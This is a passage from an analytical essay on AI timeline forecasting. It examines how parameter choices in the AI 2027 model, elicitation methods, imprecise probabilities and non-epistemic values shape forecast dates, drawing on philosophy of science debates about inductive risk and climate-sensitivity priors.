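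The group's own model is more complicated, but Lifland published some runs of it on the AI Futures Project's blog when a reader asked why he and Kokotajlo disagreed. He started from Kokotajlo's parameters, which gave June 2028. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's estimate of 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Then raising the required horizon from 1 year to Lifland's 125 years moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date from Lifland's own parameters. So 14 of the 18 months between their dates come from the horizon requirement, which nobody has measured.

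These runs compare two forecasters rather than two dates, but they allow a rough estimate for Kokotajlo's revision. If half a month of doubling time moves the forecast by 4 months, the cut from 5.5 to 4 months moves it by about 12. Going from 1 year to 125 takes seven doublings and added 14 months, an average of 2 months each. Going from 1 year to 3 takes 1.6 doublings, which come early, when doublings are slower, so they add somewhere between 3 and 7 months. The two changes add up to 15 to 19 months, about the size of the actual shift.

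The 12 months reflect judgement as well as data. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose different doubling times from the same measurements. Lifland attributes the difference to how much weight each gave to a return towards the older, slower trend. If we take Lifland's 4.5-month doubling time as what the data support, new data account for about 8 months of Kokotajlo's revision and his judgements for 7 to 11. A different choice of doubling time would change this split.

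Opus 4.6 also affects the forecast twice, through its measured horizon and through Kokotajlo's impression of it. This is legitimate if the model was more useful than its horizon suggested, but if he was impressed by the same long tasks that METR had measured, he counted the same evidence twice.

How much the data changes the forecast also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. In December, Kokotajlo reran his forecast with an exponential instead of his preferred superexponential, which moved the date from 2029 to 2034. Using a four-month doubling time as well brought it back to 2030. The faster doubling time makes the date about four years earlier under the exponential, but only about one year earlier under the superexponential.

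Lifland's median moved by a similar amount in April, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update mentions no cut in his required horizon. His published dates also include an adjustment for mistakes and omissions in the model. In December this adjustment moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, and changing it could move the date without any new data.

The group has already published a breakdown for its December model, which put the median-parameter date for a superhuman coder five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The group attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller effect from AI helping with research, one year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, one to modelling the compute that experiments need, and one to new parameter estimates. Only 0.6 years came from METR's 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected, so most of the change came from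 rethinking the model.

In a comment on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked how sensitive the forecast dates were to different kinds of news. One of the forecasters offered to quantify this, but the reader worried that authors who try to be very precise might write down what is easy to state precisely rather than what they believe. That worry is reasonable for sensitivity to future events, but it applies less to a past revision, because the old and new inputs already exist as numbers.

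### Asking experts, and working backwards from their answers

Elicited inputs vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI's internal poll, for example, was much less formal than a structured expert elicitation, in which an analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that an observer could in principle determine its value. The experts practise on questions with known answers, then privately give percentiles, often starting with the extremes so that an early central guess doesn't make the range too narrow. They then discuss their reasons and revise their estimates.

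The analyst then has to combine the experts' answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their field. In the Sheffield method, the experts agree on the distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing their views. The choice of method matters when experts disagree widely. Averaging Kokotajlo's 1 year and Lifland's 125 years on a log scale gives about 11 years, which neither of them believes. An equal mixture of their distributions keeps both views as separate peaks.

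No protocol can supply knowledge that the experts lack, and Cooke's weights help only if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real one. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift survey estimates by 10 to 15 years, even for the same definition of AGI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast date for automating all human labour was 69 years later than for machines that outperform humans at every task.

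Sometimes a forecaster gives only the final number, and a reader has to work backwards to the prior. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2036 and thinks recent progress multiplies the odds by 20. Dividing even odds by 20 gives odds of 1 to 20, or a prior of about 5%, which is between the two updated figures from Davidson's method, 2.9% and 6.1%. If the forecaster considers 5% absurd, they have to change either the factor or the forecast.

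Orr (2025), in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*, worked backwards in this way from a forecasting tournament. Participants on the website Metaculus predicted when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia, and 39 of them made 401 usable predictions. Orr assumed that people combine a prior on the total duration with the time elapsed so far:

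P(total | elapsed) ∝ P(total) × 1/total, for totals at least as long as the time elapsed.

The factor 1/total is the likelihood of finding yourself at any particular moment of an event that long. For each prediction, Orr then searched a family of bell-like curves with means between 20 and 200 days for the prior that best reproduced it.

The method has an odd consequence that Orr calls the "prior crash". Suppose a train passenger keeps predicting a 50-minute journey. After 41 minutes, this prediction implies a prior with a median of 50 minutes. After 47 minutes the implied median is 44, and after 49 minutes it is 32. With a fixed prior, the prediction should rise as the expected arrival approaches, so an unchanging prediction makes sense only if the prior's median keeps falling.

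A more natural explanation is that the passenger has new information, such as a view of the station. Orr's participants had a link to daily case counts, and the study's provisional conclusion was that the theory is incomplete, partly because it doesn't account for information people gain along the way. A prior inferred from someone's forecasts also reflects whatever influenced those forecasts but is missing from the assumed model. For example, Ray Kurzweil has kept to his forecast of 2029 for over 25 years. Applying the method to him would produce a prior that shrinks every year, but he may have kept his forecast simply because he saw AI progress as he expected.

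### Whether to publish the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using such estimates in government. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, is about the risk of human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to forecasts of dates. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by induction from similar past cases, by deduction from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for extinction from AI. There are no similar cases, and AI has no theory comparable to the one for asteroids, where scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and work out the effects of a large one.

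That leaves judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament that also supplied the growth forecasts for Cotra's model, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open models, on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting as research.

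They also argue that track records can't settle who is right about rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows every true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with a logarithmic score would take around a hundred million forecasts if the forecasters predict different events. If both predict the same events, about 100,000 would be enough, which is still far more than anyone will make.

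This last argument is weaker for timelines, because a median date of 2028 is not a claim about a rare event and everyone will find out whether it was roughly right. Timelines also rest on more data, such as METR's time horizons and the growth of compute. But the inputs people disagree about most, such as the required horizon, are as subjective as anything in the extinction forecasts, so the objection about justifying policy to the public still applies.

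The blog Planned Obsolescence replied from the other side of the debate but conceded a good deal. Its author argues that science, like a court, excludes some useful evidence so that people with different biases can agree on the rest. The post adds that people will never agree on "subtle questions of priors", but can agree on where the very large likelihood ratios are. The author is very worried about AI, but thinks loosening these norms would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good AI regulation.

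Scientific consensus may form too slowly to keep up with AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. METR has already had trouble keeping up with AI. A randomised trial found that early-2025 tools slightly slowed developers down, but when METR tried to test late-2025 tools, developers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. The author still thinks researchers could build enough of a consensus in time to support serious technical standards.

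This reply offers a way to publish forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor could partly accept, since a sceptic can use a likelihood ratio without adopting anyone else's prior. But it works only if people agree on what each hypothesis predicts. Someone who thinks progress in coding has no bearing on AGI will give METR's trend a ratio of 1, and no measurement of the trend will change that.

The forum essay *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* compares *AI 2027* to a railway project's spreadsheet that local politicians adjust until it supports their side. It argues that putting made-up numbers through a model doesn't make them any less made up. A commenter answered that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that decision-makers should give weak evidence little weight rather than exclude it. The author replied that the money could go to causes with better evidence.

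The *AI 2027* forecasters would rather guess at an important factor than leave it out, and they answer that publishing the model lets other people see the guesses and change them. Lifland made a similar case for the detailed scenario on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each is unlikely. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi adds that most other claims in the debate would do worse under the same scrutiny.

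Critics of the *AI 2027* model had a narrower complaint than Narayanan and Kapoor. One did not object to publishing such models, but said that the assumptions that constrain the result most should come first, along with tests that vary them. One of the forecasters thought that more tests would have taken much longer and left the conclusion about the same. It is hard to accept that the conclusion would have held without seeing the tests. The critics' request is also easy to meet once a model exists, because it takes only a few more runs.

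### Reporting a range of probabilities

A forecaster who finds a single number too precise can report an *imprecise probability*, which is a set of distributions that the forecaster considers reasonable. The resulting range is calculated the same way as a range over a class of priors, but it is the forecast itself rather than a test of the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster can only narrow the prior chance of AGI by some date to between 5% and 20%, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. Updating each end separately gives 21% and 56%. The range grows from 15 percentage points to 35, even though the evidence was clear, because the same ratio moves the upper end further.

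Suppose also that some precaution is worth taking only if the chance of AGI exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 10%, the precaution is worth taking under every distribution in the set. If the threshold is 40%, it is worth taking under some distributions but not others, so the forecast doesn't settle whether to take it. One common rule, called maximality, then permits either option.

In the discussion of the *AI 2027* model, a commenter recommended this approach for AI timelines. If a modeller has no reason to prefer a median of 40 or 50, the commenter would keep both and everything in between. A wide distribution doesn't solve this problem, because it still has one exact median. The commenter still trusted the intuition that AI is moving too fast for a median of 2060. But intuitions about AGI get little feedback from events, so they can't determine a parameter very precisely.

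The forecaster agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely, but thought the model was still a useful framework for thinking about timelines. The commenter replied that someone who believes this should report the imprecision, because a precise distribution could mislead readers.

Another participant objected that a range of probabilities isn't a probability, and that the argument would rule out stating a median for any unprecedented event. The commenter replied that precision should fall gradually as events become less like past events. In a separate exchange, a critic called imprecise probabilities an unmotivated complication of Bayesian reasoning. Someone defending them asked the critic to state a prior on the values of a superintelligence in 1,000 years, and to explain why that number alone represented the critic's knowledge.

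The defender's question is a good one, but ranges have a similar weakness. A forecaster who can't choose between 40 and 50 probably can't choose between 50 and 55 as the end of a range either. Ranges are also hard to score, since a forecast of 5% to 95% can never be far wrong. They seem most useful for stipulated inputs like the required horizon, where two co-authors' published medians differ by a factor of 125.

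### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Outcomes can correct a forecaster's judgement in a way that argument can't, but only if the forecast is clear enough to score. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's prediction in a form that events can prove true or false, and gives it about a 6% chance. If another forecaster gives it 50%, a failed prediction would favour the 6% forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 94/50, or 1.9, while a correct one would favour the other by 50/6, or 8.3. A failure would therefore be weak evidence about which of them to trust, and readers would need several more resolved forecasts.

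The Automated Coder is harder to score because its definition depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its engineers or give up AI for coding, a choice that no company will face. A reader pointed this out under the April update, and the group acknowledged the weakness but had found no better milestone. The philosopher Toby Ord defends looser definitions in a comment on his essay *Broad Timelines*. He argues that a crisp definition can make the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs, which people may keep for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

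When the outcome isn't known yet, forecasters can end up checking one judgement against another. Lifland added time to the *AI 2027* model's result, which moved his median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. He later wrote that 2030 "looks more right", but no superhuman coder existed yet, so he was comparing an old opinion with a newer one.

The group has compared *AI 2027* with events. In April it estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and in August it estimated 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and how it combined them. It considers public attention to AI its biggest error, though it wonders whether it chose a poor measure, and it found little sign of the centralised Chinese effort that the scenario placed in mid-2026. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. The choice of what to count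 can therefore move the date by more than half a year.

These comparisons are useful, but the group is evaluating its own work. The field has few resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues found in April 2026 that it also lacks independent validation of its influential models. They recommend that outside researchers challenge the models' core assumptions, run open sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they occur, giving these models the kind of scrutiny that climate and economic models receive.

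## Whether values shape the choice of prior

When an input is a guess, the forecaster may have chosen its value for epistemic reasons or because of non-epistemic values. An *epistemic* reason bears on whether the forecast is likely to be true. Simplicity can be such a reason, as when Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to METR's time horizons because they thought extra parameters would mostly fit noise. A *non-epistemic value* is a moral, political or practical concern, such as wanting governments to prepare in time or not wanting to look foolish. Either could lead to the same prior, so readers can't infer the reason from the prior alone.

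### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers generally accept that non-epistemic values help determine which problems scientists study and which experiments are ethical. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they also influence which hypotheses scientists accept. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

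Decision theory turns this into a formula. Let a be the cost of accepting a false hypothesis and b the cost of rejecting a true one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when the probability of the hypothesis is above

a / (a + b).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If passing a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the threshold is 99.9%.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists run this risk throughout their work, including when they choose methods and classify ambiguous data. Her examples come from animal studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer. Researchers must choose a level of statistical significance for these studies. For a given experiment, a stricter level leads to more missed harms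 and a laxer one to more false alarms. Missed harms leave people exposed to a poison, while false alarms lead to needless regulation. No measurement shows which error is worse, so Douglas thinks the researchers have to weigh the consequences.

She gives values only an indirect role. The consequences of being wrong can affect how much evidence is enough, but wishing that dioxins were harmless is no evidence that they are. In forecasting, this would let the consequences of error influence a choice between priors that the evidence supports equally well, but not override the evidence.

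### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine. A doctor who wants to inoculate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate a monkey, so no single verdict suits both. If the laboratory reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold.

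A good argument for keeping the stakes out of a forecast is that they can otherwise be counted twice, once in the forecast and once in the decision. Suppose a government thinks that being unprepared if AGI arrives within ten years would be 19 times as bad as preparing needlessly, so it should prepare if the probability is above 5%. A forecaster believes the probability is 3% but reports 6% to be on the safe side. The government then prepares, although by its own estimate of the harms it shouldn't.

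Jeffrey also criticised the minimax rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case. The statistician Abraham Wald had shown that following this rule usually amounts to using the *least favourable prior*, the one that makes the best option's expected loss as large as possible. Suppose waiting leads to a loss of 90 if AGI comes early, preparing leads to a loss of 10 if it comes late, and the other two outcomes involve no loss. The least favourable prior gives early AGI the probability p at which both options have the same expected loss, so 90p = 10(1 − p) and p is 10%. If the loss from waiting rises to 990, p falls to 1%. Jeffrey objected that using such a rule means assuming that nature is sensitive to what people like and dislike. In this example, the probability of early AGI falls tenfold because ignoring it has become more dangerous, although nobody has learned anything about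 AI.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so has still decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that the objection was serious, and added in a footnote that the difficulty might return when someone chooses the function that turns evidence into probabilities. A more recent paper, *Individual values and inductive risk*, uses Bayesian models of belief to defend Jeffrey's reply.

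### Choosing the prior is also a choice

AI forecasters face the problem that Jeffrey describes in his footnote. After failed training runs up to 10^27 FLOP, a log-uniform prior gives the next order of magnitude a 6.25% chance of being enough if the upper bound is 10^43, and 12.5% if it is 10^35. If a precaution is worth taking only when that chance is above 10%, the choice of bound determines whether to take it. A forecaster who reports only one of these numbers has chosen the bound for the user, and the same applies to reporting results from only one distribution family or model.

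A forecaster who chooses a prior arbitrarily hasn't necessarily relied on values. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) points out that a scientist could settle an arbitrary choice by rolling a die, and it isn't clear which moral assumption that would involve. Betz finds Douglas's version of the argument stronger because its conclusion is only that someone whose arbitrary choice could harm people *ought* to consider the harm.

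Values can also affect a probability without anyone intending it. *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf?* (2015) argues that prior probabilities often have mixed origins. In *Values and evidence*, Parker and Winsberg describe one way this happens. Scientists often use a model in place of background knowledge, and the model reflects what its developers considered most important to get right. In AI, METR's tasks are mostly about software, so forecasters have much better data on coding than on most other work. If researchers concentrate on coding because they worry about AI automating AI research, a moral concern has influenced which evidence exists. Parker and Winsberg think such influences are often infeasible to correct for but not especially likely to lead to wishful thinking. In *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, Parker argues that Winsberg exaggerated the effect of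 social values on climate probabilities, though she doesn't think her objections wholly defeat his argument.

### Betz's hedged reports

Betz thinks scientists can avoid arbitrary choices by claiming less. They can vary a doubtful assumption and report the range of results, or state a result as conditional on that assumption. For example, a forecaster could report both 6.25% and 12.5%, each with the upper bound it depends on, and the report would be true whichever bound is better. Betz favors this approach because he wants elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

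Douglas had objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgement. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is about as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) guidance to its authors, which lists six states of knowledge about a variable. In the lowest, scientists hardly understand the variable. In the next five, in ascending order, they know its sign, its order of magnitude, its range, the probability of certain outcomes, or its full distribution. Authors should claim no more than their state of knowledge supports.

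Many AI forecasts give a full distribution to every uncertain input. The IPCC's approach would allow a full distribution for the growth of training compute, which Epoch AI has measured. It would probably allow only a rough range for the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates differ by a factor of 125.

Several philosophers think Betz's solution fails in practice. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the IPCC still has to "translate" its claims. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers can't avoid value judgements when they communicate results to policymakers.

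Hedging by reporting a range also has drawbacks in AI forecasts. The forecaster still has to decide which priors to include, and including every prior that passes Cotton-Barratt's 30% test, for example, gives a range of 0% to 100%. Betz would accept such a result, because he thinks even a bare possibility can guide policy. A bare possibility can guide planning for the worst case, but a government that has to compare AGI with other risks needs more than that.

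### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have already had a dispute about whether a prior was cautious or mistaken. It concerned *climate sensitivity*, S, the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In a simple model,

S = 3.7/λ.

The 3.7 is the extra heating from the added carbon dioxide, and the feedback parameter λ is the extra heat the Earth loses to space per degree of warming, both measured in watts per square metre. In 2005 the climate scientist David Frame and colleagues showed that estimates of S depended heavily on whether researchers put a uniform prior on S or on λ.

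The table shows why, using a simplified example. The estimate of λ from observations is 1.23 (standard error 0.44), which corresponds to a sensitivity, S, of 3°C. Both priors cover the same range of S.

| Uniform prior on | Range of S allowed | Chance that S is above 6°C, before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, S | 1 to 10°C | 44% | 24% |
| Sensitivity, S | 1 to 20°C | 74% | 39% |
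| Feedback, λ | 1 to 10°C | 7% | 6% |
| Feedback, λ | 1 to 20°C | 12% | 7% |

When S is high, λ is close to zero and hardly changes as S rises further, so the observations fit 10°C and 20°C about equally well. A uniform prior on S puts a lot of probability on those high values, and the data remove too little of it.

Frame and colleagues suggested choosing the prior according to the purpose of the forecast, by making it uniform on whatever quantity people want to predict. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves objected in 2011 that a uniform prior on S was unacceptable. A uniform prior from 0 to 20°C gives a 70% chance that S is above 6°C before anyone looks at the data, which is hard to defend as a state of ignorance. With priors they considered reasonable, the 95% upper limit was close to 4°C. They added that changing the prior in this way would strongly affect estimates of the economic damage.

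Annan and Hargreaves's objection applies even if someone defends the thick tail as caution, because underestimating warming may be worse than overestimating it. The prior still misrepresents what scientists knew, and a government that also allows for the harm from extreme warming would count that harm twice.

The uniform prior can also look cautious when it wasn't chosen for that reason. On climate sensitivity it raises the estimated probability of dangerous warming, but on the compute required for AGI it puts nearly all the probability near the upper bound, which lowers the estimated probability of early AGI. A forecaster who used it in both fields out of habit would seem alarmist about climate and complacent about AI.

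### Where values could enter an AI forecast

Forecasters often call a bound or a median "conservative", but the word can mean either higher or lower. Someone designing a dam is conservative if they assume a larger flood. Forethought was conservative in the other direction when it gave the initial speed-up of software progress a median of 8, below all its own estimates. This protects against accusations of exaggeration, but someone more worried about being unprepared might have chosen a higher median. Using one of the estimates, 15, as the median and keeping the same fourfold bounds would raise the chance of a speed-up of at least 20 from 17% to 40%. Forethought also had an epistemic reason for the lower median, because weaker AI would already have made the easiest improvements. A reader would need an estimate of the size of this effect to judge whether it justifies the whole reduction.

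A forecaster might raise the probability of early AGI because people would be unprepared for it. The epistemic reason to raise it is that models leave things out and forecasters tend to be overconfident, but overconfidence is a reason to give more probability to both very early and very late dates. Suppose the forecast date follows a bell curve centred 20 years from now with a standard deviation of 6 years. The forecast then gives a 5% chance of AGI within 10 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 30. Raising the standard deviation to 9 years raises both probabilities to 13%. A forecaster who raises only the early one needs a further reason, such as that the model leaves out AI's help with research.

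The choice of milestone can matter even more. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that every definition of AGI depends on what some group considers valuable. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by its performance at "most economically valuable work", which treats other work as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test that requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, while some other definitions exclude physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to make such choices openly and democratically, but don't consider the choices themselves a flaw.

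Good epistemic reasons can support the same definitions. Paid work leaves records of wages and employment, so a forecast about it is easier to score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue for leaving human-like thought processes out of the definition, because whether AI needs them to match human results is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle in advance. The choice of milestone does affect the forecast date, though. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for two milestones were 69 years apart.

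Setting a burden of proof amounts to choosing a prior. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the reaction that transformative AI this century is too wild to believe without overwhelming evidence. He treats this reaction as a low prior and compares several ways of setting a prior. A forecaster can then express the burden as the likelihood ratio required of the evidence.

Karnofsky gave transformative AI about a two in three chance of arriving by 2100. Davidson's method gives AGI a 20% chance by then, so evidence would have to multiply the odds by 8 to get from Davidson's figure to Karnofsky's. Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in history. If there will be 100,000 centuries and each is equally likely to be the most important, evidence would have to multiply the odds by about 18,000 to reach even 15%. He preferred a prior of about 1 in 1,000,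 because civilisation is young and growth has been unusually fast. With that prior, the factor is about 180.

He also notes that someone who looks at the past 200 years sees steady economic growth of a few percent a year, and may think an AI-driven explosion needs extraordinary evidence. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065.

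The epistemic reason for a heavy burden of proof is that similar claims have rarely turned out true. Betz considers burdens of proof epistemic values when scientists use them to infer results. But a forecaster has to decide which claims count as similar, and someone who opposes spending on AI safety could choose a comparison that makes AGI look unlikely, while a supporter could do the opposite. Karnofsky disclosed that he was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which funded AI safety work and had produced many of the reports he relied on. This gives readers a reason to check his comparisons, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

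### Accusations of motivated forecasts

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting "invalidly arrived-at" beliefs control its funding. He believed the organisation had expected AGI in about 30 years or more, with at most a 10% chance of ruin. He suspected that researchers told the funder what it wanted to hear, and he asked insiders to correct him if he was wrong.

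One former grantee agreed that the description was roughly right for 2020, but said that Open Philanthropy had tried to avoid influencing its grantees. He said a staff member had declined to tell him their view on a question for this reason. Another commenter said that most of the AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with *shorter* timelines and higher risk, because many staff thought they could do more good there. If so, the stakes affected where the money went but not the probabilities, as Jeffrey recommended. Karnofsky replied that even a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 had been enough to motivate urgent action. He now puts the chance above 50% by about 2031. These replies rely largely on memory, and several came from people who had worked for the funder or received its money.

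Part of the argument concerned the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had badly underestimated AI progress. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed which answers the funder wanted. A commenter objected that the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than the funder's own staff did. Cotra's report had predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, nearly 30 times what the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Yudkowsky answered that the funder might secretly have wanted disagreement in that direction. The commenter replied that one could just as easily argue that a funder would want forecasters *more* extreme than itself, so as to look moderate. Because hidden motives could explain either result, the result is not evidence for them. Yudkowsky then partly conceded and put more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters were honestly wrong.

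Kokotajlo changed the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030 instead of 2050. If the same model can produce both dates, Yudkowsky asked, "why not admit that the intuition comes first"? Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, though it was hard to be sure, and agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. Even if the intuition came first, an intuition that AI will arrive soon is an opinion about the facts. To show that values produced it, a critic would need evidence that Kokotajlo wanted that answer, or that concern about the consequences of error had moved him towards it.

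Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018, hosted by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would attract people to AI without convincing them of the danger. If this is accurate, a moral concern affected what the speakers published rather than what they believed, and anyone who surveyed only published forecasts would have been misled about expert opinion.

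Yudkowsky has also criticised people who expect AI soon. He thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that the group would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication. Lifland said the scenario had never been a confident prediction for 2027.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

No study appears to have tested whether values influence AI forecasters' priors. The most direct test would change only the stakes. An experimenter could give two randomly chosen groups the same evidence about the compute requirement, then tell one group that its answers will decide a large safety budget and the other that its answers will be archived. If the groups give different priors, the stakes have influenced them. The experimenter shouldn't vary how dangerous or profitable the AI would be, because that could affect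 how much companies invest and so be evidence about when it will arrive.

Such an experiment would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1 order of magnitude, if individual estimates have a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. The 2022 tournament, one of the largest exercises of its kind, had 169 participants in all.

Researchers can also check whether a forecaster applies the same rule to every variable. Someone who widens every range for the same epistemic reason should move some forecast outcomes earlier and others later. A researcher could list all the choices the data didn't settle and note whether each one makes the forecast date earlier or later. If eight unrelated choices were each equally likely to move the date either way, all eight would move it in the same direction less than 1% of the time.

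Cotra's report shows why a short list of a forecaster's choices isn't enough to tell whether values shaped them. She raised the lifetime anchor and chose not to lower the evolution anchor. Both choices made the forecast later, but two choices would move a forecast in the same direction half the time by chance, and she gave an epistemic reason for each. A forecaster's choices may also move the forecast in the same direction because they all follow from one honest belief, for instance that AI research is harder than it looks.

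Another test is to give the same data to people with opposed interests, such as AI company staff, safety campaigners and investors betting against AI companies. If they choose similar priors, their interests probably don't matter much. If they choose different ones, the reason could still be that people who already expect AGI soon are more likely to join a safety group or an AI company. An experimenter could avoid this problem by assigning interests at random, for example by paying some participants to argue for early dates and others for late ones, then asking everyone for a private estimate. It would also help to measure how much people with the same interests disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, work on the same model for the same organisation and still disagree widely about the required horizon.
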